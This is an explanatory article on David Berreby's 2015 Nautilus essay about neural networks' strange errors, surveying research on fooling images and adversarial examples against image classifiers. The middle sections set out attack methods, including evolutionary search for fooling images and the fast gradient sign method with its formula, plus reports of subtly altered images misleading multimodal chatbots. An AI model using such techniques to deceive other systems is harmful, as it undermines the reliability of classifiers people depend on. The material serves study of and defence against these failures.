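# David Berreby's essay "Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman"

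## What the essay says and how it argues

The science writer David Berreby published the essay *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Weirdly Inhuman* in the American science magazine Nautilus on July 29, 2015. It concerns neural networks, the kind of program behind most of the progress in artificial intelligence (AI) since the early 2010s. Berreby argues that neural networks sometimes judge things in ways no person would, that nobody can work out why, and that people should therefore stop assuming machines think as they do. The essay is a work of journalism that combines his own arguments with those of researchers, drawn from conversations with them and a small set of papers, nearly all less than two years old at the time.

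Berreby wrote about people before he wrote about AI. His book *Us and Them: The Science of Identity*, about how people sort themselves and one another into groups, won the Erving Goffman Award in 2006, according to his biography on Edge, a website for essays by scientists and writers. He also kept a blog about the decisions that people no longer make for themselves, and in 2015 he was writing a book about the future of personal autonomy. That interest shows in the essay, where he repeatedly discusses dependence on AI. The more people rely on it, he writes, "the more we need it to be predictable, especially in failure". He later wrote about robots. His list of *Articles and Essays* includes a National Geographic cover story on them from September 2020, and he then started a newsletter and podcast called *Robots for the Rest of Us*.

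### Neural networks, as Berreby explains them

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, arranged in layers, whose connection strengths are learned from examples. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by the strength (or weight) of that connection, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function. A unit with inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ puts out $f(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$, where $b$ is another adjustable number and $f$ often just replaces negative numbers with zero. The input layer takes in the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the output layer gives the answer, such as a score for each possible label. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and nobody can read their workings directly.

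Berreby explains training with the example of a network learning to recognize a handwritten "d". Programmers show the network a vast number of scrawls, each labeled with its letter. When the network guesses wrong, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly so that the correct label would score higher. After thousands of examples, the network has a working rule for "d" that no programmer wrote.

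*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), one of the papers Berreby relied on, has a real counterpart to this. It describes a network trained on 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network takes in 784 numbers and produces ten scores, one for each digit. It misclassified about 94 of the 10,000 pictures kept out of training, or 0.94 percent.

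Berreby compares an ordinary program to a recipe, with every step written down, and a neural network to a restaurant order, where the customer asks for a grilled cheese and a salad and leaves the method to the kitchen. Programmers choose the result they want and a general procedure for adjusting weights, and training produces the rule. As Solon Barocas, then a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, told Berreby, "the computer uses rules that it has made". So when a network labels television static a cheetah, computer scientists have no list of its criteria for "cheetah" to check for the fault.

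The restaurant comparison is good but misleads in one respect. Unlike a diner, who cannot see into the kitchen, a researcher with a copy of the network can print out every weight and the output of every unit, but has no way to say what all those numbers mean. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming who co-wrote the paper on fooled networks, made this point to Berreby by comparing the network to an economy of six billion people. Someone who knew everything about each person still could not say what the economy would do next.

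Berreby simplifies elsewhere too. Early on he says that the architecture of neural networks "copies that of the human brain". Later he writes, correctly, that they began in the 1940s as a rough software model of the cerebral cortex and are simpler than the real thing. He also writes that training goes on until the network classifies all its training examples correctly, and that it can then recognize any future "d". Real networks often do neither. The digit network got about one picture in a hundred wrong, and the larger network that Nguyen and colleagues tested, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, ranked a wrong label first 42.6 percent of the time. These simplifications don't undermine the argument, but a reader who believes that networks copy the brain will find their odd judgments more surprising than they should be.

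### The argument step by step

The essay moves between interviews, examples and reflection, and Berreby never sets the argument out in order. Put in order, it has five steps.

1. People can understand some machine errors and not others. Berreby opens in a Brooklyn office with the roboticist Manuela Veloso, looking at desks and lamps that seem to stand behind the windows across the street but are only reflections. A robot that took them for real furniture would make a mistake that Berreby could nearly make himself. A network that labels a pattern of wavy lines a starfish, or a very slightly altered photograph of a dog an ostrich, is in his words "not right, but also not wrong in a way that people can grasp".
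2. The baffling errors are not random glitches. Researchers can produce them on purpose, and an input that fools one network often fools another.
3. So neural networks sometimes "think" differently from people.
4. Nobody can find out how or why, because the rule lies spread across hidden layers that people cannot interpret.
5. So nobody can make sure that a strange failure will not happen again.

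The argument depends most on its second step. If each network made its own peculiar errors, the problem would be bad engineering in individual systems. But Clune was surprised to find that different networks "all kind of agree what a school bus looks like", and that what they agree on includes many things no person would call a school bus. This suggests that the networks have something in common that they don't share with people. It doesn't show how often the errors occur in ordinary use. Berreby concedes that they are rare, and relies on Clune's answer that even one is too many for whoever is riding in the self-driving bus. That answer concerns how serious an error could be, and the essay gives no figures on how often errors happen.

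The last step is weaker than it looks. Engineers can often make a failure less common without knowing its cause, by testing widely and training on the cases that went wrong, much as doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But engineers who don't know the cause cannot guarantee that the failure won't recur. Berreby's wording is consistent with this (he writes that people cannot "make sure"), though readers could easily take the passage to mean that people can do nothing.

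The third and fourth steps of the argument also describe different problems. Berreby acknowledges this when he writes that the trouble is not only that machines think differently but that people cannot figure out why, yet he then treats the two as one problem. Three years later, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018), co-written by someone Berreby had interviewed, separated them. The paper uses "inscrutable" for a model whose rules defy understanding even when people can inspect them, and "nonintuitive" for a model whose rules people can follow but which rest on statistical relationships that make no intuitive sense. A model can be one without the other. A lender could use a one-line rule that ties repayment to some irrelevant-looking habit, and people would understand the rule without understanding why it worked. A huge network could agree with human judges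 on every case and still be unreadable. The remedies differ as well. Inscrutability calls for a usable description of the rules, while nonintuitiveness calls for an account of why the rules are what they are. A complete and readable description of what a network does would therefore solve the problem in the fourth step, but it might leave the network's judgments looking just as strange.

### Pareidolia, and the warning against humanizing

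Berreby answers the objection that people misidentify things too by discussing pareidolia, the experience of seeing a familiar thing in a pattern where it is absent, such as the face of Jesus in a piece of toast. He writes that when one person makes this mistake, others understand it because people all share the same mental system for seeing. Machines do not share that system, and as Barocas told him, "we can see that their pareidolia is different from ours."

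In 2015 this was an analogy, and nobody had measured it on any scale. For *Seeing Faces in Things* (2024), Hamilton, Stent and colleagues collected five thousand photographs of objects in which people see faces and ran a leading face detector on them. Two versions of the detector trained on human faces scored 3.6 and 9.8 percent on a standard measure of accuracy. Adding animal faces to the training raised the scores to 15.4 and 16.7 percent, and training on the illusory faces themselves raised them to 27.1 and 33.9 percent. Animal faces therefore closed about half of the gap between the first and last scores in one version and a little under a third in the other. Berreby was right that machines did not see what people see, but part of the difference came from the detector's training pictures, which are easier to change than a difference in kind between two sorts of mind. Humans are also not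 the only animals that respond to illusory faces. Hamilton and colleagues cite earlier work in which rhesus macaques looked longer at objects that had them.

Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, gave six vision models, all small by 2026 standards, a harder task. They showed each model illusory faces that people had read as animals, cartoons or other non-human things, and asked what kind of face it was. Three of the six answered "human" for roughly half of them. The researchers then destroyed the faces by shuffling the tiles of each picture and, in a separate test, by replacing the whole patch with its average color. On the same 400 pictures, LLaVA-1.5's "human" answers fell from 59 percent to 25 percent with shuffled tiles and to zero with flat color. Qwen2-VL's rose from 51 percent to 59 percent with shuffled tiles and to 100 percent with flat color.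 When asked to describe twenty of the flat patches, Qwen2-VL described a person every time.

No person makes that mistake, and it supports Barocas's remark better than any example available to Berreby. It also somewhat weakens the claim that people cannot find out why. Chen and colleagues did not look inside the models. They changed the input, compared the answers, and found that the face affected one model's answers but hardly affected the other's, which is a partial explanation, though far from a full one.

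The comparison with toast has another flaw. Someone who sees a face in toast usually also knows that it is toast. The classifiers in the essay had no way to indicate that an image was only static, because they had to spread their confidence over a fixed list of categories with no entry for "nothing in particular". Saying that a network saw a cheetah in the static therefore gives it too much credit.

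The essay warns against that kind of generosity. Berreby writes that humanity "shouldn't assume our machines think as we do", and he quotes a sharper version from Barocas with evident approval. Even the people who write the algorithms "want to humanize things", Barocas said, and to interpret them in line with human reasoning, when they should be ready to accept that computers do the same tasks in very different ways. An engineer who assumes that a network recognizes a school bus the way people do will test it on the pictures that people find hard, and may never try the ones that fool the network.

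In *We Built Them, But We Don't Understand Them* (2015), the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan explain how the habit arises. People design machines to do human jobs, such as driving cars and approving loans, and because the machines act like people, it seems reasonable to suppose that they think like people too. Berreby does not fully avoid the habit himself. He often puts "think" in quotation marks, but he also calls neural networks "the ablest non-human thinkers we know" and compares their answers to those of an extraterrestrial, which would still have a mind.

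### The hopeful half

Berreby thinks the strangeness might teach people something as well as being a danger. Galileo showed that the Earth was not unique, and Darwin showed the same of the human species. Joseph Modayil, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, suggested to him that computers may do this for intellect: "Artificial systems show us intelligence spans a vast space of possibilities." Clune gave the example of a flower that looks good to both a person and a bee, although the bee sees a different pattern because it sees in a different part of the spectrum. Berreby adds that neither view is an illusion.

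The flower is the best image in the essay, but the comparison works only if the static contains a real pattern for the network to detect, as the petals do for the bee. Berreby offers no evidence that it does. There is still some reason for hope, since Selbst and Barocas think machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that people would never have thought to look for.

His other example is an art show. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had made many of their images with an evolutionary program, which altered pictures at random and kept those that a classifier scored highest. Some looked like static, but in others a person who was told the label, such as "strawberry" or "prison", could see the connection. The researchers wondered whether these might pass as art, and entered a selection in the University of Wyoming's 40th Annual Juried Student Exhibition. The exhibition ran at the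 university's art museum from February 13 to March 21, 2015, according to Almirall's *The Annual Juried Student Exhibition gives students real-world experience* (2015). Nguyen and colleagues report that the jury accepted 35.5 percent of submissions and gave awards to 21.3 percent, and that the images were in both groups. Entrants did not have to say how they had made their work, and Clune told Berreby that the team sent the organizers the "fun backstory" only later.

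Berreby tells this as a story about an artist who turned out not to be human, which understates how much people contributed. The researchers built the system, chose which of its many images to submit, and decided to call them art. The classifier that scored the images had learned its categories from photographs that people had labeled. The jury's verdict shows that such pictures can please people who don't know their origin, but it is harder to say whether they show anyone a new side of strawberries.

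### Reception and place in the literature

In one published response, the blog Afflictor reprinted four paragraphs of the essay under the title *The Occasional Unexpected Weirdness Of Machine Thought*. The post misprints the essay's title as "Already Weirdly Human", reversing its meaning. In a short, apt comment above the excerpt, the blog recalls that Garry Kasparov mistook a glitch in IBM's computer Deep Blue for a human level of understanding when he lost to it at chess.

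Berreby's website describes the essay as "one of the first popular-science articles about algorithmic opacity", meaning that people can see a system's outputs but not the reasons for them. Elsewhere on the site the essay is retitled *When the Algorithm Says Your Dog is an Umbrella*, though in the essay the algorithm labels the dog an ostrich. The claim to be early holds up fairly well. Selbst and Barocas begin their own article by citing three popular articles on inexplicable algorithms, published in 2016 and 2017. The oldest, Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016), came out thirteen months after Berreby's piece in the same magazine. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan made much the same case for general readers in 2015, in answer to that year's annual question on Edge, and the worry is much older than neural networks that label photographs. In a 1987 Der Spiegel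 conversation that Eurozine has drawn attention to, the editor Michael Haller remarked that complex programs were often impenetrable even to the programmers who had written them, and that people then fell back on treating the machine as a "black box".

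## How the image classifiers were fooled, and why it works

The essay's evidence comes mainly from two kinds of experiment on image classifiers. In the first, researchers built "fooling images", which people find meaningless but a classifier confidently labels as familiar objects. In the second, they made "adversarial examples" by altering ordinary photographs too slightly for people to notice but enough to change the classifier's label. Berreby shows a few pictures from each and leaves out nearly all the measurements.

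### Fooling images

The evolutionary program that Nguyen and colleagues used needs nothing from the classifier except its scores. It keeps an archive with one slot for each of the 1,000 categories, and each slot holds the highest-scoring picture so far. It then repeats one cycle thousands of times:

1. It picks a picture from the archive at random and makes a random change to it.
2. It runs the new picture through the classifier, which returns a confidence score for every category.
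3. Wherever the new picture scores higher than the one in the slot, the new picture takes its place.

Nobody looks at the pictures along the way, so nothing in the process favors ones that make sense to people.

The researchers used two encodings, or ways of storing a picture so that it can mutate. The direct encoding stores three numbers for each pixel in a 256 by 256 image. The numbers start out random and mutate separately, so the results look like television static. The indirect encoding stores a small network that computes each pixel's color from its position. The network contains functions that repeat or mirror themselves, such as sine waves and bell curves, so one mutation changes the whole picture in a regular way. This encoding can produce recognizable objects, as it had on PicBreeder, a website where people chose the pictures they liked as parents for the next generation. Nguyen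 and colleagues had hoped their own images would be recognizable too.

The handwritten-digit network classified even static with 99.99 percent confidence after fewer than 50 generations. The photograph classifier was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, static had reached 99 percent confidence in only 45 of the 1,000 categories, and the median confidence across all categories was 21.59 percent. Patterned images reached a median of 88.11 percent after 5,000 generations, about the same as real photographs. The wavy-lined "starfish" was therefore more typical of the 2014 results than the static that Berreby keeps returning to.

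The static was an exception largely because the search stopped early. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated both experiments on the same design of network and got similar medians, 25.89 and 90.81 percent. When they raised the static search's limit from 8,000 to 50,000 tries per category, its median rose to 99.91 percent. A vision transformer, the newest of the three designs they tested, was easier to fool with static than the old network, with a median of 95.08 percent after the original 8,000 tries. They also tried a cruder method that starts from a black picture, changes one color value of one random pixel at a time, and keeps the change if the score goes up. On the vision transformer, this method reached a median of 99.61 percent after altering under 4 percent of the pixels.

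Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation is that a classifier estimates $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given a picture $x$, but not $p(x)$, the probability of meeting a picture like $x$ at all. Sorting photographs only requires boundaries between categories, and the region for each category can extend far beyond any photograph. A fooling image can therefore lie deep inside the starfish region but far from any photograph of a starfish. Fooling images still tend to contain real clues, such as the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, because the search that produces them rewards whatever distinguishes one category from the others.

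Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix the problem by giving the classifier a category for fooling images. They added 9,000 of these images to the training set under a 1,001st label, trained a second network and ran the search again. Median confidence for patterned images fell from 88.1 percent to 11.7 percent. The fix failed on digits. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and the evolutionary search still produced new ones that scored 99.99 percent.

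Even the success with photographs was narrower than it looks. When the researchers gave the second network 70 recognizable pictures from PicBreeder, it put 45 in the fooling category. It had learned to recognize the drawing program's style, which is much easier than telling meaningful pictures from meaningless ones. Retraining also helped far less when Gupta and colleagues tried it. With the old design, the median for patterned images fell only from 90.81 to 83.97 percent, and with more tries, their pixel-by-pixel method fooled all three retrained networks at medians above 97 percent.

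### Adversarial examples

The dog that became an ostrich comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ that the classifier $f$ labeled correctly, chose a wrong label $l$, and searched for the smallest change $r$ that produced it:

$$\text{minimize } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l,$$

with every pixel value staying between 0 (black) and 1 (white). They found such a change for every picture they tried, in every network they studied. For the ostrich pictures the average change was about 0.0065 on that scale. Random damage has nothing like the same effect. When they added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51 percent right. It got none right when the change was about a sixteenth of the size but chosen to mislead it.

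Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets scattered densely among normal pictures, which random sampling would almost never hit. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simpler explanation, which needs only addition. Suppose a classifier's score is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, $w^\top x$. Adding a change $\eta$ gives

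$$w^\top (x + \eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta.$$

If no input may change by more than $\epsilon$, the most damaging change raises every input with a positive weight and lowers every input with a negative one, so $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. All the small changes then push the score the same way. With $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\epsilon m n$. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move it by only about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$.

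The difference is very large for pictures because they contain so many numbers. A color picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528. If each weight has size 0.01 and each input changes by 0.007, the chosen change shifts the score by $150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times 0.007 \approx 10.5$, while random noise of the same size typically shifts it by about 0.03. Classifiers convert scores to confidence with exponentials, so an extra 10.5 multiplies the odds of a label by about 36,000. A person would not see the change. In the photograph classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues used, 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step in brightness that an ordinary image file records.

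A real network is more than one weighted sum, but designers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear in the neighborhood of a given picture. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ measure how wrong a network with weights $\theta$ is about a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The gradient of $J$ shows, for each pixel, whether raising its value makes the error larger or smaller. Their "fast gradient sign method" keeps only the direction and moves every pixel by the same small amount:

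$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This method takes one calculation, whereas the earlier one needed a search. On handwritten digits, the researchers used a much larger change, 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1, which leaves the digits readable because the originals are almost pure black and white. The network mislabeled 89.4 percent of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent. The researchers then trained a network on a mix of normal and freshly altered digits, which is called adversarial training, and the error rate fell to 17.9 percent. Training on digits with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2 percent in one version and 90.4 percent in another, as expected from the arithmetic. When the adversarially trained network was wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4 percent.

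The same reasoning applies to fooling images. A weighted sum keeps growing as its inputs move away from the training data, so a network can be most confident about the inputs least like those it was trained on. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit-recognition network 10,000 samples of pure noise, none of them evolved to fool it. For 98.35 percent of the samples, the network gave some digit a probability above 50 percent. Almost half of these wrong answers were 5s and none were 8s, so getting a network to give a particular wrong answer still takes some work.

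### Inputs that fool more than one network

Transfer is the tendency of an input that fools one model to fool another. Berreby's main example in Nautilus is a test by Dileep George, a cofounder of the AI company Vicarious. George pointed an iPhone app called Spotter at the wavy lines, and the app also labeled them "starfish", despite different lighting, a different angle and some surrounding paper in the frame. The test involved only one picture and one app.

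Nguyen and colleagues tested whether images made to fool one network would get the same label from another, using a thousand patterned images per network. Two networks of the same design, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, gave the same label to 64.4 percent of the images. Between two different designs, the figure was 20.7 percent in one direction and 17.3 percent in the other. Random guessing among 1,000 categories would produce a match about once in a thousand, so the networks clearly had something in common. But Clune's remark that they "all kind of agree" overstates the similarity, since networks of different designs gave different labels about four times in five. Even the two networks of the same design both gave the same label with 99 percent confidence for only 6.1 percent of the images.

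Adversarial examples transferred unevenly too. Among the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested, examples made for one fooled another between 2 and 87 percent of the time. The researchers also trained two networks on separate halves of the data. Examples made for one network fooled the other only 5.9 or 8.2 percent of the time, depending on direction. When the researchers enlarged the changes somewhat, the rates rose to 43 and 27 percent, compared with less than 3 percent for random noise of that size. Because the two networks had no training pictures in common, their shared weakness could not have come from particular pictures.

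Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights roughly lines up with another's. As evidence, they reported that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both mislabeled an altered digit, the two chose the same wrong digit 84.6 percent of the time. The proposal explains this agreement but not what the similar weights respond to.

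### Useful patterns that people cannot see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the networks respond to real regularities in the photographs. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label. In a two-category problem with labels $y = \pm 1$, this means that the average of $y \cdot f(x)$ is above zero for a pattern $f$. A useful pattern is a non-robust feature if a tiny, well-chosen change to the picture can reverse that correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor a dog's ears over a faint texture that predicts "dog" equally well.

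To test this, they built a training set in which every label looks wrong to a person. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until a standard network classified it as a cat, then labeled it "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels. If adversarial changes only exploited meaningless quirks of the first network, the new one should have learned nothing useful.

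The network learned a good deal. When the researchers chose the wrong labels at random, it got 63.3 percent right on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing gets 10 percent, and 87.9 percent on a simplified version of the larger photograph collection. Normal training gave 95.3 and 96.6 percent. In a harder version, the researchers tied each wrong label to the true category, so that, for instance, all dogs were labeled cats. Anything visible in the pictures then pointed to the wrong answer, but the network still scored 43.7 and 64.4 percent.

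This explains transfer, because networks trained on similar photographs pick up similar faint patterns, and a change that reverses such a pattern misleads all of them. Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs and found that those that learned best from the mislabeled set were also fooled most often by examples made for the original network. The result also gives Berreby's comparison with the flower and the bee some of the support it lacked, since the network here responds to something in the picture that people cannot see.

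Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, objected that "useful" had meant useful only for training on labeled pictures. They added three kinds of training that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. For each of the four kinds, they compared how well a network learned from one type of feature alone with how well it learned from the original pictures, and they used the lowest of the four ratios as that feature type's score. On the ten-category photographs, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. Adversarial examples also transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways.

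The reply narrows the 2019 finding but doesn't overturn it. Networks trained on the mislabeled pictures did learn to classify real photographs, so the patterns carry real information about the labels. But the patterns look more like shortcuts for passing one kind of test than like hidden features of dogs and cats. This weakens the bee comparison again, and it means that what Clune's networks had in common came partly from how people had trained them.

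### Exponential misalignment

A more recent account treats fooling images and adversarial examples as two results of one fact about size. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, consider the set of all possible pictures that a network assigns to a category with more than 90 percent confidence. To sample this set, they start from random noise, adjust the pixels step by step to raise the network's confidence, and stop when it passes the threshold. They repeat this many times and measure in how many independent directions the resulting pictures vary. If $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along direction $j$, their main measure is

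$$d = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all the variation lies along a single direction, and the number of pixel values if the variation is equal in every direction.

For small photographs with 3,072 pixel values, real pictures of one category vary in about 10 dimensions by this measure and about 20 by another, while the pictures that a standard network confidently puts in that category vary in about 3,060. For CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, the result at full size was similar, at more than 135,000 dimensions out of 150,528, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so a network classifies exponentially more pictures as cats than people would. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap "exponential misalignment".

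Nearly all of those extra pictures look like noise, which explains the fooling images. Adversarial examples exist because a category that spreads in almost every direction passes close to almost every picture, including photographs of dogs. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random picture to a category falls from about 500 to about 50 as the category's dimension rises to the maximum.

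If this account is right, networks that better resist small changes should have smaller sets, and the researchers found this pattern across 18 networks. The most robust network's set still had about 250 dimensions. In a few categories with the fewest dimensions, such as deer in one network, which had 80, pictures sampled from the set began to look like the animal.

These measurements fit the facts better than the linear explanation alone. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, attacks that take many small steps work better than the single step of the fast gradient sign method, which would be odd if networks were close to linear. But a correlation across 18 networks does not show that large sets cause the weakness, since training a network to resist small changes could shrink its sets as a side effect. The human figure of 20 dimensions is also only a stand-in, because it measures photographs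 in a dataset. People also recognize cats in cartoons, woodcuts and clouds, so the human set must be larger than that figure suggests, though it would have to be vastly larger to close the gap.

### How far the problem persists

Berreby wrote that researchers had not found a fix, and eleven years later Salvatore and colleagues reported that there was no strong universal defense and no consensus on the cause. In October 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy reported in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* that subtly altered images made GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describe the wrong thing in up to 97 percent of attempts.

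Models that resist tiny changes can still be unreliable on difficult pictures that nobody has tampered with. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models that connect images with language. One test set contains unaltered photographs that earlier networks consistently got wrong but people get right about 90 percent of the time. Another shows objects with misleading words stuck on them. Versions of CLIP trained to resist small changes scored 34.17 percent on the first and 31.6 percent on the second, both worse than ordinary CLIP. Ordinary CLIP scored only 38.25 percent on another set, which shows computer-generated animals in confusing scenes. A newer model family, SigLIP2, did better on nearly every test, so better training does seem to help with this part of the problem. The models in the study are mostly openly available components for processing images,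 so the results are weak evidence about the strongest chatbots.

### Two failures of a different kind

Two of the essay's other examples don't belong with the starfish and the ostrich. One is a nonsense essay by Les Perelman, a former MIT writing professor, that received a perfect score in 2012 from a system built to grade essays for the Educational Testing Service. Perelman's essay opens by calling college "ambiguous" and ends by blaming high college costs on teaching assistants' pay. In Nautilus, Berreby presents the grader as an example of machine learning but does not say that it was a neural network, or what it rewarded.

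Berreby's comment that big words and neat sentences cannot hide the essay's lack of thought suggests an ordinary explanation. If the grading system gave credit for vocabulary and sentence structure, it measured things that usually accompany good writing, and Perelman's essay had them without being well written. People can easily understand that mistake, and a tired human examiner might make it. Berreby goes on to say that "such screwy results" carry over from one system to another, but all his evidence for this comes from images. He doesn't report that a second grading system was fooled by the essay.

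The other example is the Google network that labeled people in photographs as gorillas or seals. The network failed on unaltered pictures of the kind it was supposed to handle. The gorilla label repeats an old racist insult against Black people, which Berreby does not mention. This failure is worse than the ostrich error in one important respect, because it happened to real users without any attacker. It also calls for different remedies. Training against tiny changes would be a poor place to start, given what Jia and colleagues found about CLIP. Engineers would do better to check which people appear in the training photographs and how often the network mislabels each group.

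## Whether machine judgment is alien, and whether people misread it

Berreby's essay treats two claims as one: that neural networks judge things differently from people, and that people go wrong by expecting networks to judge as people do. Either could be true without the other, so evidence that networks judge strangely doesn't show that people misread them. A dog knows the world largely by smell, yet most owners can predict what their dog will do. People also often misjudge their siblings, whose minds work much like their own. Researchers have tested the two claims with different experiments.

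### How people label the fooling images

People could see a link between some patterned images and their labels, which Berreby treated as a point about art. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this link experimentally in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 of Nguyen and colleagues' patterned images, explained that a machine had labeled each one as a familiar object, and asked them to "think like a machine". For each image, people chose between the classifier's label and a label drawn at random from the other images. They picked the classifier's label 74 percent of the time and did better than chance on 45 of the 48 images.

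In one harder version, the alternative was the classifier's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob it had labeled "bagel". In another, people saw all 48 labels at once. The researchers also tested eight images of static, which Berreby had singled out as having no visible connection to their labels. Participants read a label such as "robin", looked at five photographs of robins, and picked the patch of static that matched best. For all eight images, people picked the right patch more often than they would have by guessing. Zhou and Firestone noted that a very close look may reveal a small "object", often near the middle of the static. They concluded that human intuition "may be a surprisingly reliable guide" to how machines misclassify.

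In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalyzed the same data and found that the agreement was weak. The table shows the original counts of people who beat chance next to the average agreement that Dujmović and colleagues calculated.

| Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
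| Classifier's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Guess the classifier's label from 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Guess the wrong label for an altered digit | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |

Both sets of numbers are correct. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the classifier once on average, so people with two or more matches counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those with exactly one. By that standard, 45 percent of random guessers would have counted as agreeing. Beating chance shows that human and machine answers are related, and the average shows how strongly. None of the 335 people in the two 48-label tests matched the classifier on even half of the images.

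Much of the agreement also came from a subset of the images. One looked like a chain-link fence, and another had the repeating rectangles of a keyboard. On 21 of the 48 images, people did no better than chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using colors and shapes to rule out unlikely labels, so they chose ten images and replaced the random alternatives with plausible ones. For a glowing orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement fell from 49.8 percent with random alternatives to 28.5 percent, where guessing would give 25. The classifier had given its labels more than 99 percent confidence with all of those plausible alternatives available.

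People and classifiers therefore seem to pick up some of the same clues but use them differently. An orange curve suggests several possibilities to a person, while the classifier assigns one label with near certainty. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reports Zhou and Firestone's explanation that networks cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is. Someone who says that a cloud looks like a camel knows it is a cloud, but nobody trained the classifiers to make that distinction. Berreby was right that the judgments differ, but he went too far in calling them wrong in a way that people cannot grasp, since people can grasp some of them fairly well.

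### Robust classifiers still sort pictures differently

AlexNet, the network behind most of those images, is old, and engineers have since trained classifiers to resist tiny changes to a picture. If fragility were the main difference between networks and people, these robust classifiers should sort pictures more like people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using pictures built to make such classifiers disagree.

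They took four robust classifiers, two at a time, and gave each of the pair a different target from a list of eight categories, such as lion and race car. An evolutionary search then adjusted the input to an image generator, a network trained to produce pictures that resemble photographs. For a picture $x$, with target $A$ for one classifier and $B$ for the other, the search minimized

$$-\log p_1(A \mid x) - \log p_2(B \mid x),$$

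where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two classifiers' confidence scores. The total approaches zero only when both classifiers are nearly certain of their conflicting answers. Because the generator had learned from photographs, the results all contained object-like forms, unlike most fooling images.

The researchers kept 1,008 pictures and had 60 people choose between the two categories, with ten people judging each picture. People largely agreed, and the majority view of the other nine predicted a person's answer about 86 percent of the time. Each classifier matched people's answers 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time on the pictures built to target it, and did no better on those where all ten people agreed.

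The scores near 50 percent are less damning than they look. The two classifiers gave opposite answers on every picture, so each human answer matched exactly one of them, and the four scores had to average about 50. One classifier could still have scored well above the others. Reznik and colleagues simulated a classifier that sorted pictures as people do and found that it would have scored about 86 percent and lowered the other scores, but none of the four actual classifiers scored close to that.

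A fairer comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that had played no part in making the pictures. On average they matched an individual's answers 67.3 percent of the time, while two people matched each other 81.3 percent of the time. The classifiers that best resisted tiny changes matched people no better than the rest. Reznik and colleagues attribute this to robust training, which pushes a network to keep its label when no pixel changes by more than a small amount, here 4 steps of brightness out of 255, but doesn't constrain how it labels pictures that differ by more. They conclude that robustness and human-like categorization are separate properties, and that the second has to be tested on people.

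The 17 classifiers also agreed with one another only 67.2 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. On these pictures, they don't share a single nonhuman way of seeing, although Clune was struck by how much different networks had in common. The low agreement may partly reflect the researchers' search for pictures that classifiers disagreed on. Individual people may also misread pictures that others read correctly, but it would be hard to find those pictures by showing one person thousands of trial images.

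### Real features or artifacts

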